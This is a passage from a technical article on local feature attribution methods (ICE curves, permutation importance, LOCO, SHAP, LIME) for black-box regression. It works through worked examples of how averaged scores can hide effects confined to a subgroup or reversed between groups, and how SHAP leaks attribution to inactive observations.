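# Local feature attributions in black-box regression and effects confined to a subpopulation

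## Local scores and global averages

A black-box regression model is a fitted function, such as a random forest or a neural network, that predicts a number from an observation's features. An analyst studies it only by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. A local attribution, or local score, measures how much one feature matters for one observation. A global importance is a single number for each feature over the whole sample, often an average of that feature's local scores.

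Suppose a model predicts the wheat yield of a field from its rainfall and whether the farmer irrigates it. Each extra 100 mm of rain adds half a tonne per hectare to the prediction on unirrigated fields and nothing on irrigated ones. If 30% of the fields are unirrigated, the average effect of an extra 100 mm is 0.15 tonnes per hectare, which is not the effect on any field in the sample. Rainfall has a subgroup effect, meaning an effect that is present, or has a given sign, in only part of the sample. The unirrigated fields are the active observations, because changing their rainfall changes the prediction, and the irrigated fields are inactive. Irrigation is the switching variable, the feature whose value determines whether another feature has an effect.

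*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data, using a model of hourly bicycle rentals in 2011. The importance of the hour of day peaked sharply during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but these peaks largely disappeared on other days. A single importance score for "hour" combines the two kinds of day. Local scores can in principle separate them, but the local scores in common use differ in what they measure.

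### Changing or removing a feature

The most direct way to learn what a feature does to one prediction is to change it. Take observation $i$, hold its other features fixed, and record the prediction as feature $j$ runs through a range of values $t$:

$$\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(t) = f\big(t,\ x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$. This is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. An inactive observation has a flat curve. The average of the curves over the sample is the partial dependence curve, an older tool:

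$$\mathrm{PD}_j(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(t,\ x^{(i)}_{-j}\big).$$

The partial dependence curve gives the average prediction if every observation had the value $t$ for the feature. In the wheat example it rises by 0.15 tonnes per 100 mm, although each ICE curve either rises by 0.5 or stays flat. Goldstein and colleagues point out that when the model contains no interaction between a feature and the others, all the feature's ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. A difference in shape is therefore direct evidence that the feature's effect on the prediction varies between observations.

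Permutation importance turns such a curve into a number. It replaces the feature's value with values from other observations in the sample and measures how far the output moves. With squared differences, the local score is

$$P_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(f\big(x^{(k)}_j,\ x_{-j}\big) - f(x)\Big)^2,$$

the mean squared distance between the heights of the ICE curve and the observation's own prediction. A flat curve gives exactly zero. Some of the replacement values may be absurd for the observation in question, and for that reason Wang and colleagues use conditional replacement, which draws only values plausible given the other features.

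Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) removes the feature altogether. The analyst fits the model once with all features and once without feature $j$, and compares the two on an observation whose true outcome $y$ is known. The original version, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), uses absolute errors:

$$\Delta_j(x, y) = \big|y - f_{-j}(x_{-j})\big| - \big|y - f(x)\big|.$$

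The score is the increase in prediction error for this observation when the model is trained without the feature. In a simulation with six features and 1,000 observations, two features affected the outcome over only half of their range and three had no effect. The local intervals for $\Delta_j$ were above zero where a feature's true contribution was far from zero, and all the intervals for the three features with no effect contained zero. Wang and colleagues also define a local LOCO that does not require the outcome, $\big(f(x) - f_{-j}(x_{-j})\big)^2$, where $f_{-j}$ is the best approximation to the model's output without using feature $j$. Under squared loss, $f_{-j}$ is the average prediction given the other features.

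### Dividing up a prediction

SHAP starts from the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, and divides that gap among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule of division from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory, which shares out a team's winnings among its players. The rule needs a value function, an account of what the model would predict if it knew only the features in a set $S$. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, distinguish the two main choices:

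$$v_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The interventional and observational forms both fix the known features at the observation's values and average over the unknown ones, $\bar S$. The interventional form draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The observational form draws them from their distribution given the known ones, which is hard to estimate, so the interventional form is more common in practice. The two forms are equal when the features are independent, as Amoukou and Brunel (2026) note in *Regional Explanations*.

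The SHAP value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v_{B_j(\pi)\cup\{j\}}(x) - v_{B_j(\pi)}(x)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orderings of the $p$ features and $B_j(\pi)$ is the set of features that come before $j$. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, picture the features entering a room in random order: a feature's SHAP value is the average change in the expected prediction when it walks in.

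Two rules follow. The first is that the contributions sum to the gap:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The other is that an unused feature gets zero. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) states that, for a single prediction, $\phi_j(x) = 0$ if adding feature $j$ to a coalition never changes the expected prediction. It calls this rule "missingness", which can be confusing because Lundberg and Lee had given that name to a weaker convention about features absent from the input.

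The condition in the second rule covers every coalition, including those that leave out the switching variable, so a feature can be inactive at one observation and still fail it. The meaning of "no effect" also depends on the value function. A feature that the model never uses satisfies the condition under the interventional value function. It may not under the observational one, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observe in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, because an unused feature can carry information about the features the model does use.

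Lundberg and Lee proved that, among scores that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy the sum rule and two further conditions. The theorem takes the value function as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of value function matters. A report of SHAP values is incomplete unless it names the value function.

LIME has no gap to divide. It fits a simple model $g$ to the black box near one observation and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose $g$ by minimising

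$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The points $z$ are perturbed copies of $x$, the weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as their distance $D$ from $x$ grows, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated choices of $g$. In the original formula, $g$ can take a simplified, binary version of the input, but for a table of numbers the natural choice is a linear function of the features. With a linear $g$, a LIME score is roughly the slope of the prediction in a neighbourhood of $x$. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the width $\sigma$, which the user sets.

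### A feature with the same effect everywhere

Local scores can vary even when the effect is the same everywhere, as an example without any subgroup shows. Suppose that no farmer irrigates, that every field gains 0.5 tonnes per 100 mm of rain, and that fields receive 200, 400 or 600 mm equally often, independently of all other features. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the slope times the feature's distance from its mean. The other scores follow from their definitions, with LIME fitted without a penalty.

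| Local score for rainfall | 200 mm | 400 mm | 600 mm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| LIME slope per 100 mm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation, squared change in prediction | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| LOCO, squared change in prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Rainfall has the same effect in every field, but only LIME gives every field the same score. The other scores also depend on the field's position in the rainfall distribution. The field with 400 mm has a SHAP value and a LOCO score of exactly zero because its rainfall is average, although rain matters there as much as anywhere else. Scores can therefore vary between fields without a subgroup effect. Nor does a score of zero show that rainfall has no effect on a field's prediction, except with the permutation score, which is zero only if no replacement value changes the prediction.

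### Three distinctions

SHAP values and LIME slopes are signed, whereas the squared differences are never negative. A sign is needed to distinguish observations whose predictions a feature raises from those whose predictions it lowers, but signed scores can cancel when averaged over observations. With independent features, or with the observational value function, the average of $v_S(x)$ over the population equals the average prediction for every set $S$, so the average signed SHAP value is zero for every feature in every model. Cancellation can also occur within a single SHAP value. Amoukou and Brunel point out that a feature's contributions to different coalitions can offset one another, which leaves an influential feature with a value near zero. Taking absolute values before averaging over observations prevents the first kind of cancellation but not the second.

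Prediction-based scores measure change in the model's output, while error-based scores measure change in its error against the true outcome and so require that outcome. Casalicchio and colleagues reserve the word "importance" for the error-based kind and call the other kind "feature effects", though most papers use the terms less strictly. The two kinds of score disagree when a model responds strongly to a feature that does not improve its accuracy. Both kinds of score have a sign, but the sign means something different for error-based scores, where a negative value indicates that the feature made the prediction worse for that observation.

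Most of the methods exist in both versions. Leo Breiman first defined permutation importance, in his work on random forests, as a loss of accuracy. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) scores the change in cross-validated error as a feature moves across a grid of its quantiles. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied SHAP to the loss of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not apparent in the overall error, but the error-based SHAP values for one of the rooms shifted visibly when it began.

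The last distinction is between an effect in the fitted model and an effect in the data. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, give an example with two identical features. Lasso regression puts all the weight on one of them, ridge regression splits it evenly, and the predictions agree. A feature's importance score can therefore differ between the two models even though the data are the same. This can also happen when the features are not identical. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows several classifiers with low error on one simulated sample that rely on the same feature to different degrees. Covert and colleagues accordingly distinguish between the predictive power a given model gets from a feature and the power the best possible model could get from it.

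Permutation importance, SHAP and LIME describe the fitted function. LOCO with refitting reflects the data more directly, because the model refitted without a feature can compensate by using related features. A subgroup effect in a fitted model may be an artifact of the fit, and no score computed from that model alone can rule this out.

### From local scores to one number

Casalicchio and colleagues worked out exactly how error-based permutation importance breaks up into local pieces. For observation $i$ and replacement value $t$, with loss $L$, let

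$$\Delta L^{(i)}(t) = L\big(f(t, x^{(i)}_{-j}),\ y^{(i)}\big) - L\big(f(x^{(i)}),\ y^{(i)}\big).$$

Plotted against $t$, this is the observation's individual conditional importance curve, the counterpart of an ICE curve with error in place of prediction. Now imagine a square table with a row for each of the $n$ observations and a column for each of the $n$ replacement values. The mean of a row is the local importance of that observation. The mean of a column is one point on the "partial importance" curve, the average of the individual curves. The mean of the whole table is the global permutation importance:

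$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta L^{(i)}\big(x^{(k)}_j\big)\Big].$$

Averaging rows first or columns first gives the same result, so $n^2$ numbers collapse into one by either route.

One experiment used a random forest to predict Boston house prices in 166 test areas. The share of lower-status residents had the highest global importance, 32.0 in units of squared error, and the number of rooms came second with 15.6. Eighteen of the 166 areas had a negative local importance for the resident share, and removing them raised its global importance to 35.3. Keeping only the areas where that share was below 10 reversed the ranking, with 10.4 for the resident share and 29.6 for rooms. Some of that reversal must come from the narrower pool of replacement values, since swapping one low share for another changes little. Even so, the ranking depended partly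 on which areas were in the sample.

Other global scores have the same structure. The usual SHAP summary is the mean absolute value, $\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_j(X)|$. Global LOCO, in the general form that *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y) - L(f(X), Y)\big],$$

the mean of the differences for single observations. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* also offers the median as a more stable alternative, which is a poor choice for subgroup effects: in the wheat example seven fields in ten have a LOCO difference of zero, so the median is zero as well. Not every global score is an average of local ones, though. Harel and colleagues prove that this requirement is incompatible with a measure that credits each feature with its largest contribution to any coalition, because the maximum of an average is not in general the average of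 the maxima.

A global score that is an average does not determine the distribution of local scores behind it, and Wang and colleagues give this as their main reason for computing local scores. With the numbers in the table above, the global importance of rainfall is 0.4 if the three unirrigated fields in ten have an average permutation score of 1.33 and the irrigated ones score zero. It is also 0.4 for a model in which rain adds about 0.27 tonnes per 100 mm on every field. A farmer with irrigation could ignore the rain forecast under the first model but not under the second. Lundberg and colleagues say that a single number conflates the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence, and they replace the bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values with a plot that has one dot per person.

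An average of magnitudes does limit the individual scores. If the mean is 0.4, at most a fifth of the observations can score 2 or more, and if the mean is zero, practically every score is zero. But even a zero mean doesn't show that the function ignores the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function on ring-shaped data that clearly varies with a feature, although the feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Computing the SHAP value requires evaluating the function off the ring, where there are no data, and they chose the function's values there so that the contributions cancelled. To address this, they propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores, so that the average also covers combinations of values missing from the original sample.

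## Opposite effects in two halves of a sample

In the wheat example the average effect of rain was wrong for every field, but it was at least positive. An average can mislead more badly when a feature raises the prediction in one half of the sample and lowers it in the other. Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation of this kind to show what ICE curves add to the partial dependence curve:

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbf{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon.$$

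The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is standard normal. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 observations and fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

### A flat average of steep curves

$X_3$ is the switching variable. Where it is negative, the slope of $X_2$ is −5, and elsewhere it is −5 + 10 = +5. Writing $s$ for the sign that $X_3$ sets, the function without its noise is

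$$f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 5\,s\,x_2, \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x_3 \ge 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } x_3 < 0.\end{cases}$$

The ICE curve of observation $i$ for $X_2$ is therefore the straight line $0.2x_1^{(i)} + 5s^{(i)}t$, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these lines:

$$\mathrm{PD}_2(t) = 0.2\,\bar{x}_1 + 5\,\bar{s}\,t.$$

About half the observations have $s = +1$, so $\bar{s}$ is close to zero and the curve is almost flat, though rarely exactly flat. If 520 of the 1,000 observations fall in the positive half, $\bar{s}$ is 0.04 and the slope is 0.2, the same as the slope of $X_1$. An analyst who ranked the features by the steepness of their partial dependence curves would then rate $X_1$ and $X_2$ as equally important, although for every observation the slope of $X_2$ is 25 times as steep as that of $X_1$.

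The fitted model behaved as expected from the formula. Its partial dependence curve suggested no meaningful relationship between $X_2$ and the prediction, but a scatterplot of $Y$ against $X_2$ made the relationship obvious. The ICE curves split into two bundles of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling. The bundles should be thin, since $X_1$ can move a line up or down by at most 0.2.

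$X_3$ also has a flat partial dependence curve, but each of its ICE curves is a step at zero with a height of $10x_2$. These heights vary continuously from −10 to +10, so the curves do not form two separate bundles. In the fitted model, the slopes of the curves differed mainly where $X_3$ was between −0.025 and 0.025, a range Goldstein and colleagues call the region of interaction.

The cancellation does not depend on the model. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) fitted a small neural network to a similar function with slopes of +3 and −3. The network explained 94% of the variance in a fresh test set, and its partial dependence curve was also nearly horizontal.

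### SHAP values with a single hump

The SHAP values of the noiseless function can be worked out by hand. The interventional and observational forms agree because the features are independent. Since $X_1$ enters as a separate term, its SHAP value is $0.2x_1$. The contribution of each of the other two features in a given ordering depends only on which of the two comes first.

Suppose $X_2$ comes before $X_3$. The sign is still unknown, so the expected effect of $x_2$ is an equal mixture of $5x_2$ and $-5x_2$, and $X_2$ contributes nothing. If $X_2$ comes after $X_3$, the sign is known and $X_2$ contributes the full $5sx_2$. Each order occurs in half of all orderings, so the average is $2.5sx_2$. The same reasoning applies to $X_3$, because knowing the sign is of no use while $x_2$ is unknown and has mean zero. Hence

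$$\phi_1 = 0.2x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \phi_3 = 2.5\,s\,x_2,$$

and the three values sum to $f(x)$, as they should when the average prediction is zero. The even split is a general property of SHAP. An interaction between two features gives half to each, and a three-way interaction gives a third to each. In their own simulation, Herbinger and colleagues accordingly found SHAP slopes half as steep as those of the ICE curves.

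In the positive half of the sample, the SHAP value for $X_2$ is $2.5x_2$, which is uniform between −2.5 and 2.5. In the negative half, it is $-2.5x_2$, which has the same distribution. A histogram of all 1,000 values is therefore roughly flat. The model $f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 2.5x_2$, in which $X_2$ has the same effect on everyone, would produce the same distribution, so no test of the distribution's shape could distinguish the two models, however large the sample.

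Two humps in the histogram would not necessarily correspond to the two halves of the sample either. If $X_2$ took only the values −1 and 1, its scores would pile up at −2.5 and 2.5, but each pile would contain equal numbers of observations from both halves. The halves can also show up in the scores of the switching variable, $X_3$, rather than in those of $X_2$, the feature whose effect reverses. If $X_2$ runs from 0 to 2 instead, its scores become $2.5s(x_2 - 1)$, which are again uniform between −2.5 and 2.5 in both halves. The scores of $X_3$ become $2.5s(x_2 + 1)$, which lie above 2.5 in one half and below −2.5 in the other, so their histogram separates the halves perfectly.

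The mean absolute SHAP value, the usual global summary, is less misleading here than the partial dependence curve. In the original simulation it is 1.25 for $X_2$, 1.25 for $X_3$ and 0.1 for $X_1$. These values would not lead anyone to discard $X_2$, but they don't show that its effect reverses.

Adding a direction to the summary does not necessarily help. *φ-Table* (2025) ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value and then estimates a linear coefficient for each of the top ones. In a simulation with known effects, the coefficients had the right sign for every feature whose true effect was linear, but many of the other highly ranked features showed no clear direction. $X_2$ would also show none, because the best-fitting straight line through the predictions has a slope near zero, as it would for a feature with a symmetric U-shaped effect on everyone.

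### Scores plotted against the feature

Plotting each score against the feature's own value separates the two halves again. The points $(x_2,\ 2.5sx_2)$ lie on two straight lines that cross at the origin, one with slope +2.5 and one with slope −2.5. Colouring the points by $X_3$ gives each line its own colour. A point's group is hard to identify only near the origin.

Four observations with $x_1 = 0$ show why the histogram loses this information. The table uses the version of the squared LOCO score that is computed without the outcome. The best approximation to $f$ without $X_2$ is $0.2x_1$, so the difference between $f$ and this approximation is $5sx_2$, and its square is $25x_2^2$.

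| $x_2$ | Sign $s$ | ICE slope | SHAP value of $X_2$ | LOCO difference | Squared LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | + | +5 | +2 | +4 | 16 |
| 0.8 | − | −5 | −2 | −4 | 16 |
| −0.8 | + | +5 | −2 | −4 | 16 |
| −0.8 | − | −5 | +2 | +4 | 16 |

A SHAP value of +2 can come from either group. It means that the observation's value of $X_2$ pushes the prediction above the average, which happens when the value is high and the slope positive, or when the value is low and the slope negative. The squared LOCO score is even less informative, because it is $25x_2^2$ in both groups and plotting it against $x_2$ gives a single parabola. For a function of the same form, Amoukou and Brunel note that clustering on squared scores cannot separate the halves and suggest adding the signed difference. As the table shows, however, the sign identifies the group only in combination with the value of $x_2$.

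A plot of SHAP values against the feature can mislead because its slopes are not the slopes of the prediction. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 in the positive half raises the prediction by 0.5, but the SHAP value of $X_2$ rises by only 0.25. The other 0.25 goes to $X_3$, whose value has not changed. The plot still gets the direction right in this example, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show a case where it does not. In a model of heart disease, the SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient's nearest neighbours, yet raising only the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values of other features, such as angina during exercise, can also depend on age, and a plot for age alone omits those changes. Günther and colleagues propose varying the feature for every observation in the neighbourhood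 and drawing the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the plot. If the band is wide, the trend in the SHAP values is a poor guide to how any one prediction would respond.

Another approach is to label each observation directly. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two effects of a feature's value. The standalone effect is the average change in prediction when other observations receive this value. The in-context effect is the average change when this observation has its own value instead of theirs. If both are large enough to matter and their signs differ, Oh labels the feature "reversed" for that observation. On eight real datasets, Oh found that two features with almost equal SHAP values had different labels in 45–57% of cases, so the labels carry information beyond the SHAP values.

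Even so, they would miss the reversal in this simulation. The in-context effect of $X_2$ is $5sx_2$, but its standalone effect is the height of the flat partial dependence curve, which is zero. Because there is no standalone effect to reverse, Oh's rules label nearly every observation in both halves "amplified". If 60% of the sample had a positive slope instead, the standalone effect would be $x_2$, the in-context effect in the other 40% would be $-5x_2$, and most of that 40% would be labeled "reversed". The label can therefore identify a minority whose effect is opposite to the majority's, but not opposite effects in two equal halves.

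### The age of homes in Boston

Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in the Boston housing data. They fitted a random forest to predict the median home price of each census tract and examined how the predictions varied with the average age of the tract's homes. The partial dependence curve was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Some of the ICE curves rose, but this was hard to see because the curves started at very different heights.

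Their centred ICE plot removes the differences in height by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point $t^*$:

$$\mathrm{cICE}^{(i)}_j(t) = f\big(t,\ x^{(i)}_{-j}\big) - f\big(t^*,\ x^{(i)}_{-j}\big).$$

They recommend setting $t^*$ to the feature's minimum or maximum. With the minimum, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right-hand edge is the total effect of moving the feature across its range. In the simulation, the curves for $X_2$ would fan out from zero at $X_2 = -1$ and end at +10 or −10. The curves for the housing data also fanned out, but much less cleanly, and differed by up to about 14% of the observed range of prices.

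The derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve at each point. For $X_2$ in the simulation, it would consist of two horizontal lines, at +5 and −5, so a histogram of the slopes would have two separate peaks, unlike the histogram of SHAP values. Real curves have to be smoothed before their slopes mean much, especially those of a random forest, whose predictions move in jumps. For the age of homes, the slopes were close to zero below an age of about 60, and above that some were positive and others negative. A second panel under the plot shows where the slopes vary most by giving their standard deviation at each age.

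Neither plot shows the switching variable. To look for it, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the centred curves by whether a tract's average number of rooms was above the median. The predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts with large homes and fall in tracts with small ones, and the flat average had combined these two trends. This finding is about the forest, and it calls for some caution because the recorded prices are capped at 50, which can flatten the curves of expensive tracts.

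### Reading groups by eye

The number of rooms was a good guess, but colouring a plot can only confirm a switching variable that the analyst has thought to try. Guessing is harder still when there are several such variables. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, changed the simulation so that two features alter the slope of $X_2$, which can then be −8, 0, 8 or 16. ICE and derivative plots for a random forest fitted to 500 observations showed clearly that the curves differed, but not which features were responsible. Grouping the curves by slope, as Britton (2019) had proposed in *VINE*, gave a sensible division into two groups. When Herbinger and colleagues asked for five groups, the method merged them into three, some of which still mixed curves of different shapes.

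Britton lists more basic difficulties: with many observations the curves cover one another, and there is no agreed threshold for how much they must differ before an interaction counts as significant. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the result a "spaghetti plot" and illustrates it with U-shaped and inverted curves that nearly cancel out when averaged. Any single summary of these plots, such as a band of quantiles, needs its own justification.

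Divergence between curves can also be spurious. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that noise, overfitting or limited data can produce apparent differences between patients. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this. The analyst fits a model in which the feature does not interact with the others, then creates artificial outcomes by adding reshuffled residuals to its predictions. Refitting the black box to these outcomes gives an ICE plot in which any divergence is spurious. The analyst makes 19 such plots and hides the real one among them. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level.

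They applied the test to a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The partial dependence curve rose with pH. The ICE curves suggested that this held for wines with a high alcohol content, whereas for many of the weaker wines the predicted score first fell and then rose. Markers at each wine's actual pH showed that no weak wines had a pH in the range of the later rise, so the network was extrapolating there. In the line-up of 20 plots, the real one was among the most extreme but easy to confuse with at least one of the artificial ones. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that there was only modest evidence of an interaction, although the coloured plot on its own had looked like a clear case of opposite effects.

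## An effect in part of the sample, scored by SHAP and LIME

In the simulation with opposite slopes, $X_2$ affected every prediction and only the direction of its effect varied. The wheat example was different, because rain had no effect at all on the irrigated fields. A simple function with this property is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_3 > 0,\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3 \le 0.\end{cases}$$

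$X_3$ is the switching variable. Observations with $x_3 > 0$ are active for $X_1$, and the rest are inactive. $p$ is now the share of active observations. The three features are independent and have mean zero, so the two forms of the SHAP value function are equal.

### The SHAP value of a feature that is sometimes inactive

Let $s$ be 1 where $x_3 > 0$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $f(x) = s\,x_1 + (1-s)\,x_2$. The SHAP value of $X_1$ is computed from the change in the expected prediction when $X_1$ is added to each possible set of the other features.

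| Features already known | Expected prediction without $x_1$ | Expected prediction with $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_1$ | Share of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $p\,x_1$ | $p\,x_1$ | 1/3 |
| $x_2$ | $(1-p)\,x_2$ | $p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2$ | $p\,x_1$ | 1/6 |
| $x_3$ | $0$ | $s\,x_1$ | $s\,x_1$ | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | $(1-s)\,x_2$ | $s\,x_1 + (1-s)\,x_2$ | $s\,x_1$ | 1/3 |

In half of the orderings $X_1$ comes before the switching variable and contributes $p\,x_1$. In the other half it comes after and contributes $s\,x_1$. The average is

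$$\phi_1 = \frac{p+s}{2}\,x_1 = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1+p}{2}\,x_1 & \text{where } X_1 \text{ is active},\\[2ex] \dfrac{p}{2}\,x_1 & \text{where it is inactive}.\end{cases}$$

With an even split, $p = 1/2$, the two values are $0.75x_1$ and $0.25x_1$. The second should be zero if the score is to measure an effect on the prediction. Leakage here means a non-zero local score at an observation where the feature is inactive. It comes entirely from the first two rows of the table, where the set of known features omits the switching variable. In those rows the calculation averages over both sides of the switch, so it gives $x_1$ its average effect.

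The same formula applies to the wheat model, with $p = 0.3$, if rainfall is independent of irrigation. An irrigated field with 200 mm more rain than average still gets a SHAP value of +0.15 tonnes for rainfall. An unirrigated field with the same rain gets +0.65 tonnes, although the full effect of the extra rain there is 1 tonne.

The missing part of the active score goes to the other features. By the same steps,

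$$\phi_2 = \frac{(1-p)+(1-s)}{2}\,x_2, \qquad \phi_3 = \frac{s-p}{2}\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the three scores add up to $f(x)$. Take an observation with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = -1$ and $x_3 < 0$, and let $p = 1/2$. The prediction is −1, and the scores are +0.5 for $X_1$, −0.75 for $X_2$ and −0.75 for $X_3$. The +0.5 is pure leakage, and part of the score of $X_3$ cancels it.

Leakage is worst for members of a small subgroup, so SHAP scores are least reliable for the observations that have a rare effect. Suppose $X_1$ is active for only 5% of observations and $X_2$ for the rest. When $X_1$ is active, its SHAP value is $0.525x_1$ and that of the inactive $X_2$ is $0.475x_2$. If both features are uniform between −1 and 1, the inactive feature has the larger score in 45% of these cases, compared with one in six when the sample is split evenly. For the other 95% of observations, the SHAP values are $0.975x_2$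 and $0.025x_1$, and the active feature almost always has the larger score.

### Prevalence and size

The mean absolute SHAP value of $X_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_1| = \Big[p\cdot\frac{1+p}{2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{2}\Big]\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1| = p\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1|.$$

In one model of 1,000 people, $X_1$ has a coefficient of 1 for 50 people and 0 for the rest. In a second model, its coefficient is 0.05 for everyone. The global score of $X_1$ is $0.05\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1|$ in both models. If the second model is $0.05x_1 + 0.95x_2$, $X_2$ also has the same global score in both.

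The two models do differ in the score of $X_3$, which is zero in the second. In the first, with all features standard normal, the mean absolute SHAP value of $X_3$ is 0.054, slightly above the 0.040 of $X_1$. An analyst might notice the bar for $X_3$ on the chart, but a small direct effect of $X_3$ on the prediction could produce the same bar. The bar's height also doesn't show which feature $X_3$ switches on and off.

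Through leakage, inactive observations contribute a fraction $(1-p)/2$ of the global score, which is 47.5% when $p = 0.05$. Each of the 950 inactive people has a tiny score, but there are nineteen times as many of them as active people. The global score still correctly measures the average effect, because the active observations lose exactly the amount that leaks to the inactive ones.

The result also holds with more than one switching variable. Suppose $X_1$ is active only when two independent switches are both on, each with probability $1/2$. Its SHAP value is then $7x_1/12$ when both switches are on, $x_1/6$ when one is on and $x_1/12$ when neither is. The average multiplier of $x_1$ is again the prevalence, $1/4$. Among observations where $X_1$ is inactive, those with one switch on therefore receive more attribution for the same $x_1$ than those with neither on.

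A summary that gives more weight to large scores would separate the two models of 1,000 people. The mean squared SHAP value of $X_1$ is 5.75 times as high in the first as in the second. But one cannot tell from this mean alone why it is high, because a coefficient of about 0.12 for everyone would give the same figure. The natural next step is to look at the distribution of the individual scores, since their spread contains the information about prevalence.

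### One peak or several

Suppose first that $X_1$ is standard normal and half the observations are active. Within each group the scores are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.75 for active observations and 0.25 for inactive ones. Both groups are centred on zero, so the histogram of all the scores has one peak, and the subgroup shows up only as heavier tails. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, is 4.9 for this mixture, against 3 for a normal distribution. It rises to about 55 when only 5% of observations are active.

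Scores can also have heavy tails without a subgroup. A feature such as income can be heavy-tailed, and in a linear model with independent features its SHAP values are then heavy-tailed too. It is fairer to compare the tails of the scores with those of the feature. In the switching function, the scores have heavier tails than $X_1$, which rules out a constant coefficient but not a curved effect that is the same for everyone.

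If $X_1$ instead takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, the histogram has four spikes. SHAP measures the feature from its mean, so $x_1 - 0.5$ replaces $x_1$ in the formula and is either −0.5 or +0.5. The scores are then ±0.375 where $X_1$ is active and ±0.125 where it is inactive. The two groups are visible only to someone who already knows how to pair the spikes. A feature with no subgroup effect can produce the same four spikes. For example, if a feature takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 equally often and its coefficient is 1 for everyone, its mean is 0.375 and its SHAP values are ±0.375 and ±0.125.

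A 0/1 feature that is always active and has a coefficient of 1 produces two peaks in the scores, at −0.5 for people without the characteristic and at +0.5 for people with it. Several peaks are therefore not sufficient for a subgroup effect, and the normal case shows that they are not necessary either.

As with the opposite slopes, plotting the scores against the feature helps. The points lie on two lines through the origin, with slopes of 0.75 and 0.25. Because neither line is flat, an analyst could conclude that $X_1$ has a strong effect in one group and a weak effect in the other. When features are independent and interact only in pairs, the leakage can be removed by doubling each group's SHAP slope and subtracting the average SHAP slope over the sample. Here the average is 0.5, so the true slopes are $2(0.75) - 0.5 = 1$ and $2(0.25) - 0.5 = 0$. This correction fails when two switches act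 together, and an ICE curve, which is flat at every inactive observation, is a simpler check.

### Amoukou and Brunel's theorem

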